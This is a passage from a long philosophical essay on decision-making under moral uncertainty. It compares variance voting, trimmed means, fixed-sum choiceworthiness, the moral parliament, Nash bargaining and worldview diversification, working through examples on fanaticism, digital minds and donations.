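She could apply the threshold to the chance that her own donation makes a difference. But then 100,000 donors with $10,000 each would each decide that giving was pointless, even if they agreed that the 1 in 100,000 chance they could buy together was well worth having. A ceiling on utility doesn't easily rule out the donation either. Spending the $10,000 on malaria nets would save 2.5 lives, so nets are better only if the gap in utility between extinction and a long future is less than 25 billion times the utility of saving one life now.

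Rejecting fanaticism also makes less difference than it seems to if we are unsure how much value exists elsewhere. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the heavy tails that the archaeology argument requires. If so, stochastic dominance alone would in many cases favour long shots with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

Other arguments do depend on very improbable outcomes. Russell cites an estimate of Bostrom's on which cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives. The reduction is tiny, but whether the argument also depends on an improbable outcome turns on the probability of the vast future behind the estimate. Tarsney's case for longtermism when influence fades quickly is a clearer example, because it depends on star-powered digital populations, to which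 he gives a probability of one in a billion. In his model, $1 million adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to humanity's chance of survival. Multiplying these figures gives about 2 × 10⁻²³, roughly a tenth of the probability on the devil's last ticket. A threshold of one in a million would exclude the digital populations from the calculation.

Newberry's digital Milky Way could fall above or below a threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities, depending on how likely the reader thinks it is. A reader who gives it a 1% chance isn't relying on a very improbable outcome, but one who gives it a one-in-a-billion chance is. Ordinary doubts about digital consciousness or the total view don't make the argument fanatical, because few people put the probability of either anywhere near as low as one in a million.

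## Rescaling moral theories so that each has equal say

Another way to stop a high-stakes theory from dominating the result is to rescale the theories before averaging them, so that none has more influence than a person's credence in it warrants. Philosophers call this *normalisation*. It also gives people who think moral theories have no common scale a way to average them.

The principle of *equal say* holds that if someone has the same credence in two theories, those theories should have the same influence over what she does. Ted Lockhart, who proposed an early rule of this kind, compared it with counting every voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels. The principle is meant to prevent an assumption about how two theories compare from favouring one of them at the outset. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) give an example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal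 and intertheoretic comparisons*. If we assume that the total view and the average view agree about worlds with one person, the total view has far more at stake in almost every real choice, whereas the average view has far more at stake if we assume that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

An obvious objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say reflects anything about how theories really compare, but they agree that it can guide people when no real comparison exists, or when the real one would let a theory with a tiny credence dominate the decision.

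### Equalising the range or the variance

Lockhart's rule gives the best option on every theory the same score, and does the same for the worst:

R(A) = (CW(A) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest choiceworthiness that the theory assigns to any option. The worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1.

*Variance voting*, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer, equalises how spread out the values are:

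Z(A) = (CW(A) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average choiceworthiness of the options according to the theory, and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Under either rule, a person then averages the rescaled scores, weighting each theory by her credence in it. If every option is equally good according to a theory, σ is zero and the rule does not rescale that theory, since it can't affect the choice.

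Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and three options.

| Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 | T1 rescaled | T2 rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | −1.22 | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.41 | −0.09 |

The mean is 5 on T1 and about 6.33 on T2, and the standard deviations are about 4.08 and 4.50. Option B wins, although it isn't the best on either theory. Equalising the range also favours B, with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying every value on T2 by a million would multiply its mean and standard deviation by a million too, so the rescaled scores wouldn't change.

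Scoring the options only by their rank on each theory would tie all three, because it ignores how close B is to A on T2. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject rank scoring for theories like these because it ignores the sizes of the gaps between options.

### The case for variance

Sepielli objected that Lockhart's choice of the range was arbitrary, because one could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Earlier, the economist Amartya Sen had mentioned a rule that amounts to equalising the gap between the average option and the worst.

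These alternatives fail a simple test. Suppose there are ten options. On the first theory, nine are worth 0 and one is worth −10. On the second, nine are worth 0 and one is worth 10. The theories are mirror images, so a method that gives them equal say should treat them alike. But the gap between the best option and the average is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so equalising that gap would multiply the first theory's values by nine relative to the second's. Sen's rule has the opposite bias. Equalising either the range or the variance passes the test.

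The range depends only on the two most extreme options, which creates a different problem. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a woman with 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which value can't go above ten billion happy lives or below ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. If we equalise the theories' ranges over all the choices she might face, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

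Equalising the variance should help here, because most options on her version of utilitarianism are far from the extremes, but I doubt that it helps enough. Suppose half of all possible options break the absolutist rule, so that a lie is two standard deviations worse than not lying on that theory. Suppose also that a fraction q of possible options are worth plus or minus ten billion lives on utilitarianism and the rest are worth about zero. The utilitarian standard deviation is then √q × 10¹⁰ lives. Saving a family of four outweighs the 1% credence in absolutism only if q is below about 4 in 10¹⁶. If q is one in a million, equalising the variance still implies that she should give her family away.

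MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offer two formal arguments. One starts from the premise that a theory on which all options are equally good can't influence any choice. They treat the values that a theory gives to n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and measure how much say the theory has by its distance from the nearest point where all the coordinates are equal. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate gives Lockhart's range instead, and adding up the absolute differences gives a third rule, based on the average distance from the median. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

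The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person's credence is divided, and we add a small amount of credence to one theory. The chance that this changes her choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the values the theory assigns them. If her choice changes, the benefit according to the theory is also proportional to that gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and averaging squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Someone who cared only about the chance of changing the choice would equalise the average gap instead of the variance.

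Variance is the only measure that both arguments support, so it is the natural choice for anyone who already accepts that moral theories should have equal say. But neither argument is a reason to accept that they should.

### When the list of options changes

With two options, the choice of statistic makes no difference. Under variance voting, the better option on each theory scores 1 and the worse one scores −1, however far apart they were before rescaling, so the option with more credence behind it always wins. In Baker's example of the trivial lie, the options differed by 110 units on Kantian deontology and by 1 unit on utilitarianism. After rescaling, they differ by 2 on both. The woman has credence 2/3 in utilitarianism, so lying scores 1/3 and telling the truth scores −1/3.

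This can make a person's choices cyclical. In a case from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, someone has credence in three theories that rank three options differently.

| Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | C | B | A |
| 0.3 | A | C | B |
| 0.3 | B | A | C |

She should choose B when offered A or B, with 0.7 of her credence behind it. She should choose C when offered B or C, again with 0.7, and A when offered C or A, with 0.6. They count this cycle against rescaling within a single choice, though not as a decisive objection.

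Adding an option can also change how the others compare. In the example with T1 and T2, suppose her credence in T2 is 0.52. If A and C are the only options, A wins. With B added, A scores −0.16 and C scores −0.14, so C ranks above A. This reversal doesn't affect her choice, because B beats both, but in other cases adding an option that nobody would choose can change the winner.

### Rescaling over every possible choice

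MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to equalise the variance over all the choices a person might face. The exchange rate between two theories then stays the same across choices, which prevents the circles. A particular choice can also matter more on one theory than on another, so a white lie can be serious for a Kantian and trivial for a utilitarian, as long as the two theories have equal variance overall.

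The difficulty is choosing how much weight each possible option gets in the calculation. A person's current beliefs about which options she will face won't work, because the exchange rate between theories would change as she learned more. They propose using her "fundamental prior", roughly the credences she would have before seeing any evidence, but nobody can write this down. They admit that people will often have very little idea how an option compares across theories, and reply that they are describing what it is correct to do, not a procedure for working it out. That distinction is respectable in ethics but less satisfying here, because someone with no other way to compare her theories turned to normalisation for an exchange rate she could use.

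Baker notes that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively take the other side in *Moral Uncertainty*, rescaling only over the options actually available. Both proposals appeared in 2020 and they share two of their three authors, which suggests the choice is hard.

The set of options over which theories are rescaled also affects whether the total view can still decide the result when credence in it is low. Greaves and Ord's overpowering argument needs an exchange rate between theories that stays fixed as the population at stake grows. Rescaling over all possible choices provides such a rate, but rescaling within a single choice between two options does not.

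Suppose that one possible option in a million secures 10³⁰ happy lives and the others are worth almost nothing by comparison. The standard deviation of the options' value on the total view is then about 10²⁷ lives. Someone who could secure the 10³⁰ lives outright would have 1,000 standard deviations at stake on that view. If a rival view opposed this by two standard deviations, a credence of about 0.2% in the total view would decide the matter. But a donation that raises the chance of securing those lives by one in ten billion is worth 10²⁰ lives, or a ten-millionth of a standard deviation. On these figures, the total view has almost no influence over what an ordinary donor does.

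The answer depends on how common such options are, which real donors don't know. If value has no upper limit, the standard deviation may be infinite, and then the formula gives no exchange rate.

Even within a single choice, one theory can still overpower another to some extent if there are enough options. Suppose that, on the total view, one option out of 100 is much better than the others, which are all equally good. That option is then about ten standard deviations ahead of the rest. If a rival view divides the options evenly into good and bad and puts this one among the bad, it ranks the good options two standard deviations above it. The total view then wins with a credence of about 17%, though not with 1%.

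### Singer and the Dude

Baker argues that normalisation avoids fanaticism only by ignoring real differences in stakes. He imagines someone who has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view about helping the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Dudeism mainly teaches that life is complicated and people should take it easy. Surely this person should put much more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians, yet equal say gives the two outlooks the same influence.

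Rescaling over all possible choices doesn't answer this objection. It helps with the white lie, because a Kantian takes lying more seriously than most other choices. But on Dudeism nothing matters very much, and equalising the variance stretches its values until bowling matters, on average, as much as saving lives does on Singer's view.

A better reply is that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance voting only for theories that have no common scale. If we can tell that more is at stake on Singer's view than on Dudeism, the two have a common scale, and we should average them without rescaling. Otherwise, there is no difference in stakes for rescaling to erase.

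I think this reply succeeds, but it removes most of normalisation's appeal as a way to prevent fanaticism. A theory is fanatical only if its stakes are much higher than those of its rivals, and that comparison requires a common scale. To prevent fanaticism, we would therefore have to normalise in exactly the cases where the reply rules it out.

Rescaling also removes any difference between a theory and its amplified versions. This is welcome to anyone worried about a version on which everything matters a million times more, but it is another loss for anyone who believes that moving from Benthamite to kinship utilitarianism really raises the stakes.

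### Removing extreme values

Other proposals keep a common scale but change how the theories' values combine. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, first define fanaticism. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any set of theories and any set of options, one can add further theories, with a total credence of at most k, that alone determine how the options are ranked. A rule is "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

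They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. Choosing the option with the best worst-case value across theories is also Pascalian, because that rule ignores credences. They propose two replacements. The *trimmed mean* discards the theories with the highest and lowest values for an option, up to a credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. It resists added theories only if their total credence is k or less. The *highest median* ranks options by their middle value, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical for any k below 0.5.

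In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two burning rooms. One person is in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness | 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −1 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −2 |

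The robot goes right if it maximises expected choiceworthiness, but left under the trimmed mean, because deontology's 0.01 is below the 10% limit. It also goes to the left room under the highest median.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that if one theory has more than half of the credence, the median ignores all the others, whatever their stakes. They suggest that a trimmed mean with a moderate k is probably the best compromise. But under a trimmed mean, a small change in credence can have a huge effect. Suppose someone has credence in only the total view and a person-affecting view, and k is 10%. If her credence in the total view is 10%, that view has no influence. If it rises to 11%, her whole credence in it counts, and with 10³⁰ lives at stake the total view decides the result, so she goes from ignoring the far future to caring about almost nothing else.

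### Giving each theory a fixed number of points

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to keep equal say and still leave room for differences in stakes. Each theory has the same number of points, s, to divide among the options in proportion to their value:

P(A) = s × CW(A) / ΣCW

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options, and no value may be negative. If one option is much better than the others on a theory, it gets nearly all the points. If the options are nearly equal, they get similar numbers of points, and the theory has little effect on the choice.

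Leicht's example compares a world of a trillion people with well-being 100 and a world of a hundred people with well-being 101. Each theory has 100 points to divide between the two worlds. On the total view, the larger world gets almost all of them. On the average view, it gets 49.75 and the smaller world gets 50.25. The total view therefore prevails if its credence is above about 0.5%. Its influence is still limited, because no theory can put more than 100 points between two options. For the same reason, an absolute prohibition poses no special problem.

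The results depend on where each theory's zero is, and many theories don't fix one. For example, a $10,000 donation to AI safety might raise the chance of a vast future from 50% to 50.00000001%. If zero is extinction, the total view splits its 100 points almost evenly between donating and not donating, with a gap of one hundred-millionth of a point. If zero is the expected value of not donating, all 100 points go to donating. The difference in expected value between the two options is the same in both cases. When a theory has no natural zero, Leicht allows us to choose one that expresses how much is at stake, but that assumes we already know how much is at stake.

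Dividing an option into parts can also change which option wins. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a theory that gives all 100 points to lying and 0.4 in one that gives all 100 to honesty. Lying wins by 60 to 40. If we list "lie today" and "lie tomorrow" separately, each gets half of the first theory's points, and honesty wins by 40 to 30. Leicht, adapting an approach from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, weights each option by the share of the possibilities it covers. Each lie then counts half as much towards the total, so it keeps its 100 points. This works when one option is plainly a piece of another, but in most choices people would have to agree on how to divide up the possibilities.

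Leicht concedes that the rule may give a high-stakes theory too little influence over decisions with enormous consequences for the far future. He suggests that a person could have more credence in consequentialism for large questions about populations than for everyday choices. That is odd if a credence is a degree of belief that a theory is true, since the total view can't be true on large questions and false on small ones. The suggestion makes more sense if the person believes a mixed theory, with one principle for populations and another for personal conduct.

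### Adjusting credences to the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, go further and adjust credences separately for each option. They argue that a small robot can apply a rule reliably but may predict distant consequences badly, so it should rely less on a theory wherever that theory requires such predictions.

They prove that this can violate unanimity, the principle that an option that is better on every theory should rank higher. In their example, a robot can save insulin in the left room or a patient in the right one. It starts with credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where they exist and consequences where they don't.

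| | Act utilitarianism | Two-level utilitarianism | Adjusted credences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.87 | 2.61 |

The left room is better according to both theories, yet the right room scores higher. For the left room, both theories rely on the robot's poor predictions, so their relative credences stay the same. For the right room, only act utilitarianism relies on them, so most of the credence moves to the theory with the larger numbers. With the original credences, the right room would have scored 1.2.

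Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit a larger share of women than of men in every department but a smaller share overall. They don't think it is a defect. I find that hard to accept, because the robot chooses an option that is worse on every theory it takes seriously. Bad predictions are a reason to be unsure how much good an act will do, and the robot could represent that doubt in the values without changing its credence in either theory. The proof doesn't affect Leicht's suggestion, because he would use the same credences for every option within a decision.

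### Digital minds after rescaling

In a choice between two options, normalisation makes the number of digital minds irrelevant. In the earlier example, the present generation could sacrifice 0.1% of its well-being to reduce the risk of extinction. With 10¹⁸ digital lives in prospect, a credence in the total view of about 7 in 10 million relative to the person-affecting view was enough for the total view to determine the choice. After rescaling, the total view determines the choice only if it has more than half of the combined credence in the two views, whether there are 10¹⁸ or 10³⁰ lives in prospect.

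The chance that digital minds will be conscious also becomes irrelevant, unless it changes which option is better on the total view. Lowering it from 50% to one in a billion shrinks the gap in value between the options, but rescaling restores it. Evidence that the minds would suffer could still matter, because it could reverse the total view's ranking of the options.

Rescaling can give small costs far too much weight. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in a person-affecting view and 0.4 in the total view, and can create a trillion happy digital minds at no cost to anyone. Neither option is better on the person-affecting view, so the total view settles the choice and she should create them. If creating them would cost one living person a penny, not creating them would be better on the person-affecting view. Rescaling makes that penny matter as much on the person-affecting view as the trillion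 minds do on the total view, so she should not create them, because she has more credence in the person-affecting view.

With more than two options, the result depends on which other options are included. Suppose a government has credence 0.6 in the total view and 0.4 in a person-affecting view, and can spend money on protecting the long-run future or on people alive now. If these are the only options, it should protect the future. Now suppose it could also fund a reckless project that would greatly increase the risk of extinction. The figures are in each theory's own units.

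| | Total view | Person-affecting view | Variance voting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the future | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Help people now | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Reckless project | −10 | 0 | −1.13 |

Helping people now wins when the reckless project is on the list, even though nobody is considering that project. Extinction is so bad on the total view that including the project makes the gap between the other two options small after rescaling, and the gap shrinks further as the project puts more digital minds at risk. The government could leave the project off the list because it would never choose it, but then its policy towards the far future would depend on which bad options it chose to list.

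## Bargaining between theories and dividing resources

In bargaining methods, a person imagines that each moral theory she takes seriously has a representative, gives each representative power in proportion to her credence in the theory, and does whatever the representatives would agree to. These methods don't add up the theories' values, so they don't need a common scale or a rule for rescaling those values.

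### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched the best-known bargaining approach, the *moral parliament*, as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly correct. Newberry and Ord develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). If someone has credence 0.3 in a theory, its delegates hold 30 of the parliament's 100 seats. The delegates can trade votes and propose new options before they vote.

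Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51 of 100 seats would win every vote and never need to compromise. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even delegates for a theory with 90 seats then have a reason to bargain with the other ten, to avoid a 10% chance of something they consider terrible. But a view the person thinks is almost certainly false could win the lottery. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, and then pick the option with the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed to believe this, though real politicians would see through it.

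In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| Kira's moral views | Seats | Acceptable dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pie |
| Pigs count but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals count | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine, curry |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

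That verdict is doubtful. The curry is the worst dish for the 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, while the linguine is the best or second-best dish for 90 of the 100 delegates. The curry looks like the natural compromise only if Kira's enjoyment matters much less than the lives of clams, but the parliament was supposed to avoid such comparisons between theories. Unless someone specifies how the delegates bargain, readers can easily read their own preferred answer into the result.

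Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B is worth 1 and 10, and option C is worth 5 on both. The expected choiceworthiness rule never selects C, whatever the exchange rate between the theories, but a parliament might. However, tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5.5 on each theory, so if the delegates rank gambles by expected value, they should all prefer the coin toss to C.

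### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imaginary debate with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. The person chooses the option with the highest value of

N(A) = Πᵢ (uᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(A) is the value of option A according to theory i, and pᵢ is her credence in that theory. The *disagreement point* is what would happen if the representatives failed to agree, and dᵢ is its value according to theory i. The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all the theories together. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point according to every theory.

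Suppose a donor has credence 0.1 in a far-future theory, on which each unit of money spent on the far future is worth a million, and credence 0.9 in a present-focused theory, on which each unit spent on people alive now is worth one. Neither theory gives any value to the other's cause, and both value the disagreement point at zero. If the budget is one unit and a share x goes to the far future, the product is

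N(x) = (1,000,000x)^0.1 × (1 − x)^0.9

The million multiplies the product by about 4 no matter how the donor divides the budget, so it doesn't affect which division is best. The product is highest when 0.1/x = 0.9/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.1.

| Share for the far future | Nash product | Expected choiceworthiness, if the units are comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.49 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 2.88 | 10,001 |
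| 50% | 1.99 | 50,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 100,000 |

The expected choiceworthiness rule puts the whole budget into the far future. The Nash solution puts 10% there, and would still do so if each unit were worth 10³⁰.

Unlike My Favourite Theory, the formula gives the same advice when a person splits one theory into several versions. If the donor divides her credence of 0.1 equally between two identical copies of the far-future theory, their terms multiply to x^0.05 × x^0.05 = x^0.1, which is the original term.

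### What happens without a deal

The 10% depends on the disagreement point. Let f and g be the values of the disagreement point on the far-future and present-focused theories, measured in shares of the budget. As long as the result lies between 0 and 1, the Nash solution gives the far future

x = f + 0.1 × (1 − f − g)

Each cause gets what it would have had anyway, plus a share of the remainder in proportion to credence.

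| If the representatives fail to agree | f | g | Share for the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor spends nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Half the budget goes to people alive now | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Half the budget goes to the far future | 0.5 | 0 | 55% |
| People alive now suffer a loss as bad as losing nine budgets | 0 | −9 | 100% |

In the last row, a theory with credence 0.1 gets everything because the other theory would lose a lot if bargaining broke down, and so has to accept poor terms. For a theory with credence 0.01 to get everything, the other theory's loss would have to be at least as bad as losing 99 budgets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this outcome and conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than the expected choiceworthiness rule but is not immune to it. They are unsure whether the condition holds in realistic cases.

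The negotiation between moral theories is imaginary, so no fact determines what would happen if it failed, and somebody has to choose that outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities: doing nothing, letting a randomly chosen theory decide everything, and combining the worst available result on each theory. All three give the far future 10% in the simple budget case, but they can lead to different results when there are more options.

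In one of their cases, a grantmaker named Abdullah has four applications and is unsure whether animals count.

| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and the disagreement point is the worst available result on each theory. Equal exponents don't affect the ranking, so the scores below omit them. Without the rat research, the disagreement values are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease scores (15 − 10) × 9 = 45, and the cash scores (10 − 10) × 10 = 0. With the rat research, the disagreement values are −50 and 0, so the cash scores 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project 65 × 9 = 585. Adding the rat research, which Abdullah would never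 fund, changes which application he should fund, much as the reckless project did under variance voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point after excluding any option that is worse than some other option on at least one theory and no better on the rest. They note that the same fix works for rescaling.

### Trading one issue for another

Bargaining is most useful when theories assign importance to different things. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a hypothetical case in which Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of extinction or to helping homeless people. The table gives the value of each combination under each theory, with utilitarianism first.

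| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which averages 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one choice, the representatives can trade. The utilitarian concedes on the killing, which makes little difference on her theory, and in return the whole $1 million goes to reducing extinction risk. This trade is worth 9 on both theories. So a far-future theory can get more than its proportional share of the money if its representative has something else to give up.

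The advice therefore depends on which choices Jenny considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and consider it a serious objection to bargaining. The only grouping that isn't arbitrary would cover every choice in her life, and nobody can do that calculation. Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament faces the same dilemma. If it meets separately for each decision, it can make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. It can also cycle between three options, as variance voting does.

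### Giving each theory its own money

Some philosophers treat moral theories as owners of a person's resources. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours charities for future generations. The theories agree about everything else in her life. It seems natural for her to split her donations 60/40. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar approach, in which representatives of the theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain.

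*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops these ideas into the Moral Marketplace Theory. If the representatives reach no deal, each spends its own share on whatever its theory recommends. This gives a rationale for the disagreement point and makes a proportional split the default.

The representatives depart from the default only when they can all gain. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the values are

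Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the two programmes cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If they agree to put everything into malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on both. The Nash solution gives the whole budget to nets, even though they are neither theory's first choice.

Dividing resources among theories in proportion to credence also limits how much morality can demand. Someone with credence 0.05 in Singer's demanding view and 0.95 in a view on which giving is optional would have to give only 5% of her spare money, whereas the expected choiceworthiness rule might require her to give nearly all of it.

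Kaczmarek and colleagues use the ordinary Nash formula, without credences as exponents, and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. The difference matters when one theory comes in several versions. Suppose two theories have credence 0.5 each, and a trade between their representatives saves $6 million to divide. The ordinary formula gives each theory's cause $3 million. If we list the second theory as two identical versions with credence 0.25 each, its gain appears twice in the product, and its cause gets $4 million. Using the credences as exponents restores the equal division.

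They also present their bargaining theory as a way to avoid fanaticism, since multiplying all of a moral theory's values by a million doesn't change the bargain. But a moral theory with little credence can still win most of the budget if its representative would otherwise do something terrible on the other theory. Suppose a donor has credence 0.1 in a theory that favours creating as many digital minds as possible and 0.9 in a theory that favours reducing suffering. On the second theory, a dollar spent on creating digital minds does 20 times as much harm as a dollar spent on reducing suffering does good. Without a deal, the result on that theory is 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.1, which is worse than spending nothing. Suppose there is also a harmless project that is half as good as creating digital minds on the first theory and neutral on the second.

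Under the ordinary Nash formula, the whole budget goes to the harmless project. If credences are used as exponents, the project still gets 39%. The first theory recommends creating digital minds, so its representative isn't bluffing. The suffering-focused theory has 90% of the donor's credence, but its representative has to give up a large part of its share to prevent the other representative from doing harm with the remaining 10%.

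### Choices that cannot be divided

A donor can divide a budget, but many moral choices are all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless a bystander pushes a man named George in front of it. The bystander has credence 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in a theory that forbids it, but she can't divide the choice in proportion to those credences.

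Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. This works well when there is a good compromise. In another of their cases, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and a flood is coming. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns every animal in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. A canary counts as much as a giraffe on Singer's view and a quarter as much on Shelly Kagan's.

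| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

Both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the coin toss, so they agree on it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues list its values as 16 and 8, which doesn't affect the result.)

There is nothing to trade in George's case, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the bystander pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option the lottery would be most likely to select, which here means leaving George alone. But when there are only two options and no possible deal, that rule ignores the stakes and picks the option with more credence, as variance voting does.

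Randomising can also seem odd when the money could be split instead. If a donor's theories value each extra dollar as much as the last, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula ranks a 60/40 split no higher than a 60/40 lottery for the whole budget. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, and take this as a sign that the formula doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

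In reply to the problem of small worlds, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person should consider together all the choices she can make now. Jenny can settle both choices at once, so she should make the trade. The rule is sensible, but it makes what someone ought to do depend on how far ahead she can plan. If Jenny learned about the $1 million only after deciding whether to kill, she could no longer make the trade.

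Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected choiceworthiness rule. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt softened this conclusion in the published version of their paper, where they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### Ignoring the size of the stakes

If the far-future projects in the budget example turned out to be a million times less effective, they would still get 10% of the budget, as long as they remained the best use of money under that theory. This protects the donor against inflated estimates, but it also makes her ignore good evidence about how much her money could achieve.

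Bargaining also treats moral and factual doubts differently. Suppose a donor is certain of a moral theory on which digital minds count if they are conscious, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are. If enough of them will exist, she maximizes expected value by spending her whole budget on them. Now suppose she is certain that they are conscious but has 10% credence in the moral theory on which they count. Under bargaining, they then get about 10% of the budget. She therefore has to know which kind of doubt she has, the same difficulty Sophie faced when deciding whether to eat chicken.

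Kaczmarek and colleagues think the difference in treatment may be justified, partly because moral theories may not share a scale of value. They also think someone who is morally uncertain should look for the best compromise between theories rather than the best gamble. These reasons for treating the two kinds of doubt differently don't help a donor who can't tell the two kinds apart.

### Funding several worldviews at once

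Large donors already divide their money in a similar way. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky described *worldview diversification* at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview combines moral beliefs, factual beliefs and beliefs about method, so a funder can divide money between worldviews without having to separate these kinds of belief.

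Karnofsky used chickens to illustrate the problem. He estimated that each dollar spent on campaigns against cages spares 200 hens and makes two years of each hen's life 25% better. That equals 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for every cent. A leading malaria charity saves a year of human life for about $100. If a hen-year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much. If chickens don't count at all, the campaigns do no good.

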